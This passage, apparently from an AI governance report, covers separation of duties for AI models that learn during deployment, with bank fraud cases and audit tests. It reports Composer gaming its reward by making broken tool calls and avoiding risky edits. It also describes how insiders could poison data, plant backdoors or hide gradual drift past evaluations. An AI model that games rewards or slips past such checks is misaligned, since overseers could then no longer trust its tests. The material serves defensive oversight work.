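The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The role matrix depends on the freeze because each signature in it applies to one fixed package or set of weights.

With a new version every five hours, five updates would pass in the 25 hours an approver needs to read 1,500 examples, and a six-week outside review would describe a model about 200 versions old. Test results from an old version may be of little use for judging the new one. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found that models that pass tests can misbehave after a single harmless update. Developers have also relied on doing safety training last, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that learning during use removes this last-mover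 advantage.

The division between the people who train a model and the people who run it also blurs. An engineer who changes the system prompt changes the answers users see, and so changes the user reactions that become training data. Whoever writes the code that records user behaviour also affects that data. At first, Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call (a request to read a file or run a command, for example). Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it. Discarding the examples had in effect changed the reward, although it looked like routine data cleaning. Under the role matrix, a change to the reward needs a data approver's signature.

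Users also supply training data. If an update draws on a million interactions and 90 of them are poisoned, an approver who reads 100 at random has less than a 1% chance of seeing one. An outsider with enough accounts could attempt to poison the data this way, so the collusion threshold for this attack is zero employees.

Finally, the release test may stop being independent of the training signal. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open-source version of Cursor's method, describes training a model on whether users accept its suggestions, then releasing it if the acceptance rate has gone up. A model that flatters users or hides its mistakes would do well in both training and the release test. Jackson and colleagues do run separate tests before each release, and they argue that real users expose cheating that a simulated test would reward. That seems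 right for broken tool calls, which annoy users, but it is much less convincing for a model secretly loyal to someone else, because users who get working code from it have no reason to complain.

### Dividing control of the update rule

If people cannot approve every version of a model, they can approve the update rule, which is the procedure that produces each version. It takes the current weights and a batch of data and returns new weights. It also includes every limit on that process: which interactions may be used, how they are scored, what the system discards, how much the model's behaviour may change, and what makes updating stop.

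This only works if each update is a separate run. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning* distinguishes separate runs from online learning. Each run has identifiable inputs and produces a version that someone can test before it goes live, whereas in online learning the model changes with each new observation. Composer is updated in separate runs, and a developer that wants to keep any separation of duties should do the same, however short the interval between them.

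Three groups then divide the work, with the release authority behind them.

| Action | Rule setters | Update operators | Test keepers | Release authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the update rule | do | may suggest | – | approves |
| Running an update | – | do | – | – |
| Changing the tests or pass marks | – | – | do, in pairs | – |
| Rolling back to an earlier version | – | may request | do | – |
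| Choosing the fixed reference version | – | – | propose | approves |

No one person may change both the rule and the tests. A rule setter who could also edit the tests might admit a new kind of data and delete the questions that would reveal its effect. With duties divided as in the table, loosening both takes four people: a rule setter, the release authority and two test keepers. Loosening the rule alone takes only the first two, and that may be enough to allow tampering that the tests would miss, so the release authority needs to treat a rule change as seriously as a new model.

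An attacker who stays within the rule needs none of these people's consent, so the limits themselves matter. Limiting how far the weights move is not enough. The Rio Times also describes an MIT experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing just 0.016% of its weights. The rule therefore has to limit data and behaviour directly. It can, for example, cap how many interactions one customer may contribute. With a cap of ten per update and five updates a day, a single customer could still supply 90 examples in two days. It is unclear whether poisoned examples spread over several updates work as well as those in a single update, but the cap should apply over months in case they do.

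The rule should also limit where a lesson from user feedback applies. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one user's reply may justify a change only under some conditions, or no lasting change at all. A nurse who complains that the assistant won't discuss maximum doses may be right about her own conversations, but her complaint is a poor reason to change what the assistant tells everyone.

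Small software choices can undo the separation of duties. *SoftModel* (2026) presents a system that learns freely in a working copy but changes the version in service only through a test gate, and keeps the test data out of all training. Its developers later found two gaps in the audit records and fixed them. Saving an unrelated setting can no longer erase the safety limits stored beside it, and the size limit now applies to a whole change, including any automatic adjustments. Before the first fix, an operator could have removed a limit by accident, or removed it deliberately and claimed it was an accident.

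### One daily update, and a failed test

Suppose the company's assistant now trains once a day on users' reactions. At midnight the system locks the day's interactions in write-once storage, drops those from customers who have not consented or have reached their cap, and hashes the rest. A data approver then reads a random sample. She has little chance of finding 90 planted examples, but she may well notice that thousands of people are rewarding the same bad behavior.

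An operator, or an agent acting under the operator's identity and limits, starts the update. The system checks that the rule matches the approved hash and that the run begins from the version in service. The run trains a working copy. When it ends, the test keepers' program fetches the new weights and runs two sets of questions, as *RADE* (2026) recommends. The persistent set stays the same from day to day, and the fresh set reflects changes in what people ask.

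*RADE* also offers a simple measure of how much behaviour has changed between version *t* and the next:

*D*(*t*, *t*+1) = Pr[ *g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*) ]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome version *t* gives for request *x*, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Tonight 60 of the 10,000 persistent questions have a different outcome from yesterday, so *D* is 0.6%, under the company's limit of 1%. But the set includes 400 dangerous questions about medicines, and the model must refuse at least 396 of them. It refused 397 yesterday but only 388 tonight, so the update fails.

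Yesterday's version stays in service, so users notice nothing. The operator is tempted to rerun the update with a different random seed. If a bad update has a 5% chance of passing the tests by luck, five attempts raise that to 23%, so the rule allows only one more attempt, and only after the operator has removed specific data and logged the reason. He finds that users had given high ratings to frank answers about overdoses, and removes those ratings. The second attempt refuses 395 requests and also fails.

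Updating stops. The operator may ask the test keepers to accept 395, one question short of the pass mark. They should refuse, because a pass mark has no effect if it can be lowered whenever an update fails. The rule setters propose excluding all ratings on medical answers, and the release authority approves the new rule four days later. By then the assistant has missed four updates, which is a small loss for most products but an irritating one for a product marketed as learning fast.

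If the update had passed, the system would have given it to a small share of users first. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes a production system for gradually withdrawing the inputs that models use, with preset limits on the scope, rate and duration of each change. It can automatically pause or reverse a change when a monitored metric crosses a threshold. The test keepers should set those thresholds, since the thresholds are also tests.

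### Rolling back

Developers still need to test a new version before deployment even if they can reverse it quickly, because monitoring can trigger a reversal only after a bad version has started doing harm. The best comparison comes from robotics. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), researchers deliberately inserted worse versions of a robot's software. Without a test gate, these versions reached deployment and reduced the robot's reward by about 14.5%, with wide variation. Performance recovered after roughly one more round of training in 11 of 12 cases, but in the other it did not recover during the experiment. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), another robotics study, reports that rollback succeeded in about 80% of attempts when conditions changed after an upgrade, and that performance recovered only partly.

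Both studies concern faults that show up as poor performance. A backdoor causes no drop in performance, so a developer may discover it months later and have to work out when it arrived. If the developer has kept a year of daily versions and can recognise the backdoor's behaviour, it can test the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on, finding the first bad version in about nine tests. This assumes that the backdoor remained in every later version.

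Returning to the last good version of a model does not remove the bad versions' influence from the training data. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), each updated model is released to users, and their interactions with it supply the training data for the next round. Cursor's cycle works the same way, so a bad version affects the data its successors learn from. The company has to exclude every interaction with the bad versions from future training, which is easy if a log records which version produced each answer. It cannot just remove the planted examples and replay the later updates, because the remaining data came from users talking to a tampered model.

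Stored notes need to be reversed separately from model weights. A tampered version may have written thousands of notes about users, and restoring earlier weights does not remove them. *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends keeping the reversal of stored material and the reversal of model versions separately auditable, so that investigators can tell which one ended the problem.

Test keepers should hold the power to roll back a model because operators have a reason to keep their newest version running. One test keeper should be able to do it alone at any hour, within the limits described earlier for emergency access. A second should review each rollback within a day, because the first could abuse this power to cancel a correction, such as one that removed a bias she liked. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that version approval and rollback authority belong in the safety case, the documented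 argument that a system is safe enough to use, rather than in administrative arrangements made after release.

### When every update passes and the sum does not

Cursor has already seen a slow change of this kind. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Asking is often sensible, so no single instance looked wrong. But a quirk in the reward meant this incentive never reversed, and the share of responses with edits kept falling until Cursor's monitoring caught it. The change was unintended, but an insider who understood the limits could cause a similar gradual change on purpose.

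Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and a rule rejects any update that lowers this rate by more than 0.2 points from the previous version. If each daily update lowers it by 0.1 points, every update passes, and after 100 days the model refuses 89%. Better daily tests would not help much. Even with 10,000 newly drawn questions, the sampling error on a 99% rate is about 0.1 points, so one day's decline cannot be distinguished from chance.

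The remedy is a second comparison, with a fixed reference version that went through the full release process. If the rule also forbids a drop of more than one point from the reference, updating stops on the eleventh day. The same reasoning applies to *RADE*'s measure. Changes from one version to the next can add up, and the total is limited only by their sum:

*D*(0, *T*) ≤ *D*(0, 1) + *D*(1, 2) + … + *D*(*T*−1, *T*)

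With a limit of 1% a day, more than a third of outcomes could in principle change in 40 days. The changes will often partly cancel out, and comparing the current version with the reference version shows whether they have. The company must keep the reference version runnable so that both versions can answer the fresh questions, which roughly doubles the cost of testing.

*RADE* acknowledges that its measure can miss changes in what the answers say. If version 100 answers the same questions as the reference but recommends one supplier's products in half of them, every outcome is still "answered" and *D* is zero. A secret loyalty could look like this. Someone therefore has to compare the content of the answers too. A person who reads a few dozen pairs side by side, without knowing which version wrote which answer, may notice a slant that a score does not measure.

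The reference version has to be replaced from time to time, because a product that improves for a year will differ from the original for good reasons. But each replacement resets the measured drift to zero, so someone who wanted to hide drift would argue for a new reference at a convenient moment. The developer should choose the replacement dates in advance, perhaps every three months, put each candidate reference through a full release evaluation, and keep comparing new versions with the old references. The release authority then has to explain in writing any large difference from the reference of a year ago.

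Testing every model each day becomes impractical when each user's model has its own weights. A service with a million individually trained models that asked each one 10,000 questions a day would need ten billion test answers daily. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that testing after each step is infeasible when updates are frequent and specific to a user. They propose running copies of a system through simulated experience before release, to map how learning could change it, and using monitors to forecast how deployed copies will change. They warn that forecasting may run into limits like those in other dynamical systems, where small differences grow. A developer could use the first proposal as a release test for the update rule, running it for 90 simulated days with ordinary and hostile users and rejecting it if too many copies end up outside the limits. Once the service is running, test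 keepers can check a random thousand models a day, but this means closely examining systems shaped by private conversations. Wilf-Townsend raises the same privacy concern about individual monitoring.

### The nearest existing rule

Medical device regulators have already had to decide how to approve a product that will change. For instance, a company may want to retrain its scan-reading AI software as new scans arrive, and a new application for every version would be slow. The FDA finalised guidance on this in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. The guidance lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its marketing application. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) describes the changes in such a plan as pre-authorised.

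According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the agency has reviewed the plan as part of the application, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each. This is close to approving an update rule, but someone outside the company reads the rule before it takes effect, a check that AI developers lack.

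The plan works best when a manufacturer can say beforehand what will change. Retraining on scans from two new types of machine, for example, is a specific modification with a specific test. The developer of a general assistant that learns from whatever users do would struggle to write an impact assessment, because the changes aren't defined in advance. The developer could still list the kinds of behaviour that updates may alter, such as tone or coding style, and keep everything else fixed until the next full release, including refusals and any preference among companies or governments.

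The three parts of the plan also don't assign roles within the manufacturer. A single engineer could design the modification, validate it and put it into use while following the plan exactly, unless the manufacturer's other procedures prevent it. The plan guards against ill-considered changes by honest companies, so a developer worried about insiders has to add the division of duties itself. The guidance applies only to medical devices, though. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators of general AI might come to govern how developers allow their models to change, a similar idea on a much larger scale. Meanwhile, a developer could agree to get an outside auditor's approval before adopting its update rule, and again whenever the rule changes or the model in service reaches its maximum allowed distance from the reference.

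## Testing whether the separation holds

An auditor who approves an update rule also needs to know whether rule setters, operators and test keepers are separate in practice. A role chart shows what a company intends, but staff may be able to do much more than their roles allow. The four cases below, from two banks and two AI companies, show how this happens. They are public because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

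### Barings, 1995

Nick Leeson was head trader at the Singapore futures business of Barings, a British merchant bank. He was allowed to trade for clients and to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Japanese exchanges, which carries little risk. Banks normally have a separate back office that settles trades and checks them against outside records, but Barings put Leeson in charge of both trading and the back office. From 1992 he made unauthorised trades and hid the losses in an error account numbered 88888. According to *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the collapse, he asked a systems consultant to remove the account from the daily reports to London. The account still appeared in another file sent to London, but nobody there analysed that file.

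In August 1994 Barings' internal auditors called Nick Leeson's two roles an excessive concentration of powers. They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques and signing off two kinds of reconciliation. A regional manager promised that Leeson would stop "with immediate effect", but Leeson kept all four duties. The Independent reported that the same audit had linked the bank's profits to keeping him as long as possible.

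In January 1995 another auditor found a discrepancy, and Leeson explained it with an invented trade and a doctored payment statement. On 23 February a settlements clerk on secondment from London asked him about a different discrepancy. Leeson left the office and fled the country that night, according to Kong's *Collapse of Barings*. He later pleaded guilty to two charges of fraud and forgery.

Barings had lost £827 million, more than it could absorb. The Chancellor told the British Parliament (Hansard, 1995) that the official inquiry could not determine Leeson's motives or whether he had acted alone, because of legal obstacles to getting evidence from Singapore. He also said that the outside auditor in Singapore had judged the controls there satisfactory.

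### Société Générale, 2008

French rules required strict independence between the staff who make trades and the staff who validate them. Société Générale complied on paper, because the assistants who recorded trades for Jérôme Kerviel's desk reported to the operations division and not to the traders. But in a decision published in Banque de France's *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), the regulator found that the assistants lacked the necessary independence in practice, and that traders on the desk could create, change and delete trades in the computer system. The bank had a project to stop this, but it was not due to reach Kerviel's desk until later in 2008.

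Kerviel made huge bets on share indices and entered fictitious trades that seemed to cancel them out. He then deleted the fictitious trades before anyone asked the other party to confirm them. *Mission Green* (2008), by Société Générale's own inspectors, reports 947 such trades and seven forged emails. His activity set off 93 alerts, according to the trade article *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, and staff were too ready to accept his explanations. The inspectors found that control staff had mostly followed their procedures. They asked the required questions but seldom checked the answers further.

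Accounting staff discovered the fraud in January 2008 while checking how much capital the bank had to hold in case its trading partners defaulted. The bank lost €4.9 billion closing Kerviel's positions, and the regulator fined it €4 million.

French courts convicted Kerviel, who maintained that the bank had known about his risk-taking. A prosecutor rejected that claim in 2016, according to Société Générale's own statement, *Kerviel case*. It is less clear whether he had help. The inspectors found that his trading assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades and had emailed him a figure close to his hidden profit. They could not question the assistant during the criminal investigation and left the matter to the courts, so their report gives grounds for suspicion but does not establish the assistant's guilt.

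### ByteDance, 2024, and xAI, 2025

In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for what it called malicious interference with model training (Fortune, 2024). It then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleges that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy about how it allocated resources. ByteDance says he disrupted a research project but no official projects. A Beijing court accepted the case, which does not mean that it found the claims true. An intern may have had enough access to disrupt model training, but the press reports don't describe what review his code changes needed, so it is unclear which control failed.

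xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has admitted to two unreviewed changes to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025 users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, said that an employee had added it without asking for confirmation, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 one morning and had circumvented its review process for prompts. It promised to publish the prompts, add checks that staff could not bypass and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. All this comes from the company, which did not name the person behind the May change.

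xAI had a review rule in May, but one person could still change what Grok told the public. Both changes came to light because they were clumsy enough for users to notice. A prompt that slightly favoured one supplier might have lasted much longer.

### How the separation gave way

Leeson's case shows how people can keep permissions from a former job. He began as a settlements clerk in London, went to Singapore to manage operations, and then qualified as a trader, and nobody made him choose between operations and trading. The equivalent at an AI developer is an evaluator who joins the post-training team and can still sign test results.

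A second failure is that approvers sign off on requests without reading them. Barings' London office sent Leeson the money that covered his losses without checking his requests against known trades. The bank's managers believed they were lending clients more than £300 million and did not ask why those clients had put up only about £31 million as security.

The available evidence shows no shared accounts in any of the four cases, and the Société Générale inspectors found no sign that Kerviel had used a colleague's login without permission. But the fictitious trades his assistant entered had the same effect as a shared account. The log attributed trades to two people although, if the suspicion was right, they were part of one scheme. A researcher who asks a junior colleague to submit a dataset for her creates the same kind of false record.

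Exceptional access can also become routine. Kerviel's desk exceeded its risk limits so often that the bank treated the limits as warnings, although the rules required them to be binding. When his manager resigned in January 2007, the post stayed empty for two and a half months, and Kerviel approved the March results of his own main portfolio. An AI developer's emergency account can likewise end up in everyday use.

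The last failure is a reviewer who depends on the person under review. In *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank*, an extract published in The Independent, Leeson later said that the back-office staff would carry out any request he made. The same problem arose at Société Générale, where the assistants had a different boss from the traders but worked with them all day. In July 2007 the operations division asked Kerviel's assistant to explain a discrepancy, and the assistant asked Kerviel and passed on his answer unchanged.

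### Start with live permissions

An assessor should first calculate the collusion threshold from the permissions in the live systems. She exports the access lists for data storage, the training cluster, the deployment tools and the logs, then adds anyone who can change those lists. She includes service accounts, contractors, AI agents and staff on leave.

Access lists can be wrong, so an auditor should ask a few people in each role to try a forbidden action on a dummy dataset. At Société Générale, only assistants were supposed to enter certain accounting corrections, but the software also let traders enter them. One trader, Jérôme Kerviel, used them to hide his profits.

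Suppose the chart gives a threshold of 3, but the live lists show that a former evaluator can still sign test results and that an on-call engineer can edit the system prompt without approval. Because the engineer can act alone, the actual threshold is 1. Any path with a threshold of 1 should worry the assessor. So should any gap between the chart and the live figure, since it suggests that nobody has compared them recently.

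The figure may miss a path. It may also be right only on the day the assessor measures it, if a manager removes some permissions beforehand and restores them later. She should measure it without notice and read the past year's record of access grants.

If the threshold is 1, the company should fix that before it pays for the remaining tests, because measuring how carefully approvers read is of little use when an attacker can go around them.

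### Compare approval time with the amount of material

Next, the assessor checks whether approvers had time to read what they signed. At a minute each, reading the 1,500 new examples in an update takes 25 hours, and reading a sample of 100 takes 100 minutes. An approver who signs after 40 minutes has not had time to read even the sample.

Before looking at any individual approver, the assessor can compare the time needed to read all the material with the hours the approvers have for it. If they have too few, some of the material must go unread. Société Générale had this problem. According to the trade article *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, PwC found a mismatch between the bank's control staff and the amount of trading. The regulator added that these staff were so busy processing trades that they focused on clearing anomalies instead of asking what had caused them.

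The most worrying pattern is an approval time that hardly changes with the size of the package. If ten times as much data takes the same 15 minutes to approve, the approver is probably reading only the summary.

Review times can mislead in both directions. A file left open over lunch looks like careful reading. An approver who downloads the data may seem to have spent no time on it, and one who knows the subject may need less time. Once approvers learn that the company times them, they can wait before they click. The assessor should also check which examples the approvers opened and ask some approvers to explain a recent decision.

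### Count rejections, and follow the answers

An approver who never rejects anything may be careless, or may have received only good work. The number of packages they have handled helps to tell which. If approvers reject 8% of packages on average, the chance of an approver rejecting none of 20 by luck is 19% (0.92²⁰). For 60 packages the chance is below 1%, so an assessor who finds no rejections among that many should ask for an explanation.

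She should also look at whose packages get rejected. Société Générale organised its control staff by product, so it had no way of noticing that many anomalies came from one trader. An AI developer that counts problems only by approver could miss a proposer whose packages each cause a small problem with a different reviewer. If a research lead's packages have never been rejected while her colleagues' have, approvers may be deferring to her.

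Rejection counts are easy to distort. Approvers who need to look strict can reject packages for formatting errors, so the assessor should count those rejections separately from rejections over content. A low count can also have an innocent explanation, since proposers may fix problems in conversation before they submit.

A simple count of questions, such as the 93 alerts at Société Générale, doesn't show whether anyone checked the answers. In November 2007 Eurex, a derivatives exchange, asked the bank about Kerviel's trading strategy. The compliance staff sent his explanation to his manager for checking, and the manager did not react. An assessor can take 30 past queries and record how many ended with evidence from someone other than the proposer, such as the contractor who supplied a file. If nearly all of them ended with the proposer's own word, reviewers are mostly recording explanations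 without checking them.

### Review every emergency, including the unrecorded ones

The emergency access log contains only the emergencies that people declared. xAI's account of the May change describes someone who got around the review process, which an emergency log might never have recorded. The assessor should therefore start by listing every system prompt, checkpoint and run configuration that went into use in the past year, then look for an approval for each. Any change with neither an approval nor an emergency record is a serious finding, even if it was harmless.

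She then reads every declared emergency. Warning signs include a recurring reason, a session that stayed open after the problem ended, and a cluster of sessions just before release dates. She should also check who explained each emergency. When Société Générale's risk department reported in October 2007 that Kerviel's desk had exceeded its limit, Kerviel himself replied. His two immediate managers were copied on the email, but neither investigated the cause.

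Staffing gaps deserve the same attention, because a company may not think of them as emergencies. The assessor can list the periods when an approver was away or the post was vacant, and find out who signed in the meantime.

An empty emergency log may mean that the company had a quiet year, or that staff have such broad everyday permissions that they never need emergency access. The result of the first test usually shows which. A sudden fall in entries after the company tightens its rules is also ambiguous, because engineers may have found another way in.

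### Plant harmless changes

The last test measures whether reviewers notice bad changes. The company submits changes that contain a deliberate but harmless fault and records how many the reviewers stop. A planted dataset might list a source that does not exist, or teach the model to end every answer about tea with the same odd phrase. A planted configuration might include a file that nobody approved.

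Without safeguards, an insider caught poisoning data could claim that it was part of the test. Two people outside the training teams should choose the planted changes and register the hash of each one before submitting it. The training system should refuse to load anything with a registered hash, so that a planted change that passes review never reaches a model.

Reviewers should know that the company plants test packages, but not when. If it mixes 20 planted packages with 400 real ones over a year, a reviewer who suspects every package has to read them all, which is a good outcome. Some planted packages should carry senior researchers' names, with their consent, to test whether reviewers treat those packages differently.

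A rejection counts as a successful catch only if the reviewer identified the planted fault. Someone who returns the tea dataset because of a missing form has not noticed the planted phrase. The company should avoid punishing individuals for missing a fault, or reviewers will start warning each other about the tests.

An assessor should worry more about one obvious planted fault that gets through, such as a nonexistent source, than about several subtle ones, because anybody who opened the file would probably have seen it. A perfect score can mislead if the testers keep reusing the same kinds of fault, and it may not carry over to other types of data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports that methods of finding backdoors in one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often fail in another, such as language processing. Human reviewers who catch faults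 in one type of data may likewise miss them in another, so the company should plant faults in each type it uses, including code, conversations and reward rules.

### Fourteen out of twenty

Suppose reviewers stop 14 of 20 planted changes, or 70%. With so few tests, the true rate could be quite different. The usual exact method finds the lowest rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result, by solving

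Σ C(20, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.025, for *i* from 14 to 20

The left side is the chance of stopping 14 or more if the true rate is *p*. Solving for *p* gives a lower limit of about 46%, and a similar equation for 14 or fewer gives an upper limit of about 88%. With this 95% confidence interval, reviewers could be missing anywhere from one change in eight to more than half. Stopping 56 of 80 would also be a 70% rate, but it would narrow the interval to roughly 59% to 80%.

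The range matters if an insider can try again. Suppose she submits three changes of this kind and nobody investigates the rejections. The chance that at least one gets through is 66% if the true rejection rate is 70%, and 32% to 90% across the interval. If the company investigates after the first rejection, her chance of getting one through before then falls to 30% (12% to 54%). Following up rejections can therefore help more than making reviewers slightly more attentive.

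The interval accounts only for luck in a sample of similar changes. It also assumes that the tests are independent, which fails if two careless reviewers are responsible for all six misses. And an insider does not choose her method at random. The 20 results might break down like this:

| Planted fault | Stopped | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Source that does not exist | 8 of 8 | 63% to 100% |
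| Configuration that differs from the plan | 5 of 6 | 36% to nearly 100% |
| Subtle pattern across many examples | 1 of 6 | under 1% to 64% |

A skilled insider would use the third kind, of which the reviewers caught one in six. She might do better with a method the testers did not think of. Some poisoned data, like that of the Phantom Transfer attack, might get past any reader. She also has time to study the reviewers, and can learn who is less careful at the end of the week and who doesn't open every file.

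The score also doesn't measure collusion. A bribed approver could stop all 20 planted changes and then approve a harmful change that her accomplice told her about. Her perfect record would make her more useful to the accomplice, because others would be less likely to check her approvals.

A stronger test gives capable people the freedom an insider has. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models, while teams from the intelligence agencies test the developers' infrastructure. A developer could run a smaller version by giving an outside team the access of a post-training researcher for three months, on a model it will never release. Any successful attack would show the company a way around its controls that it had missed. An insider with three years and the trust of her colleagues might still succeed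 where the team failed.
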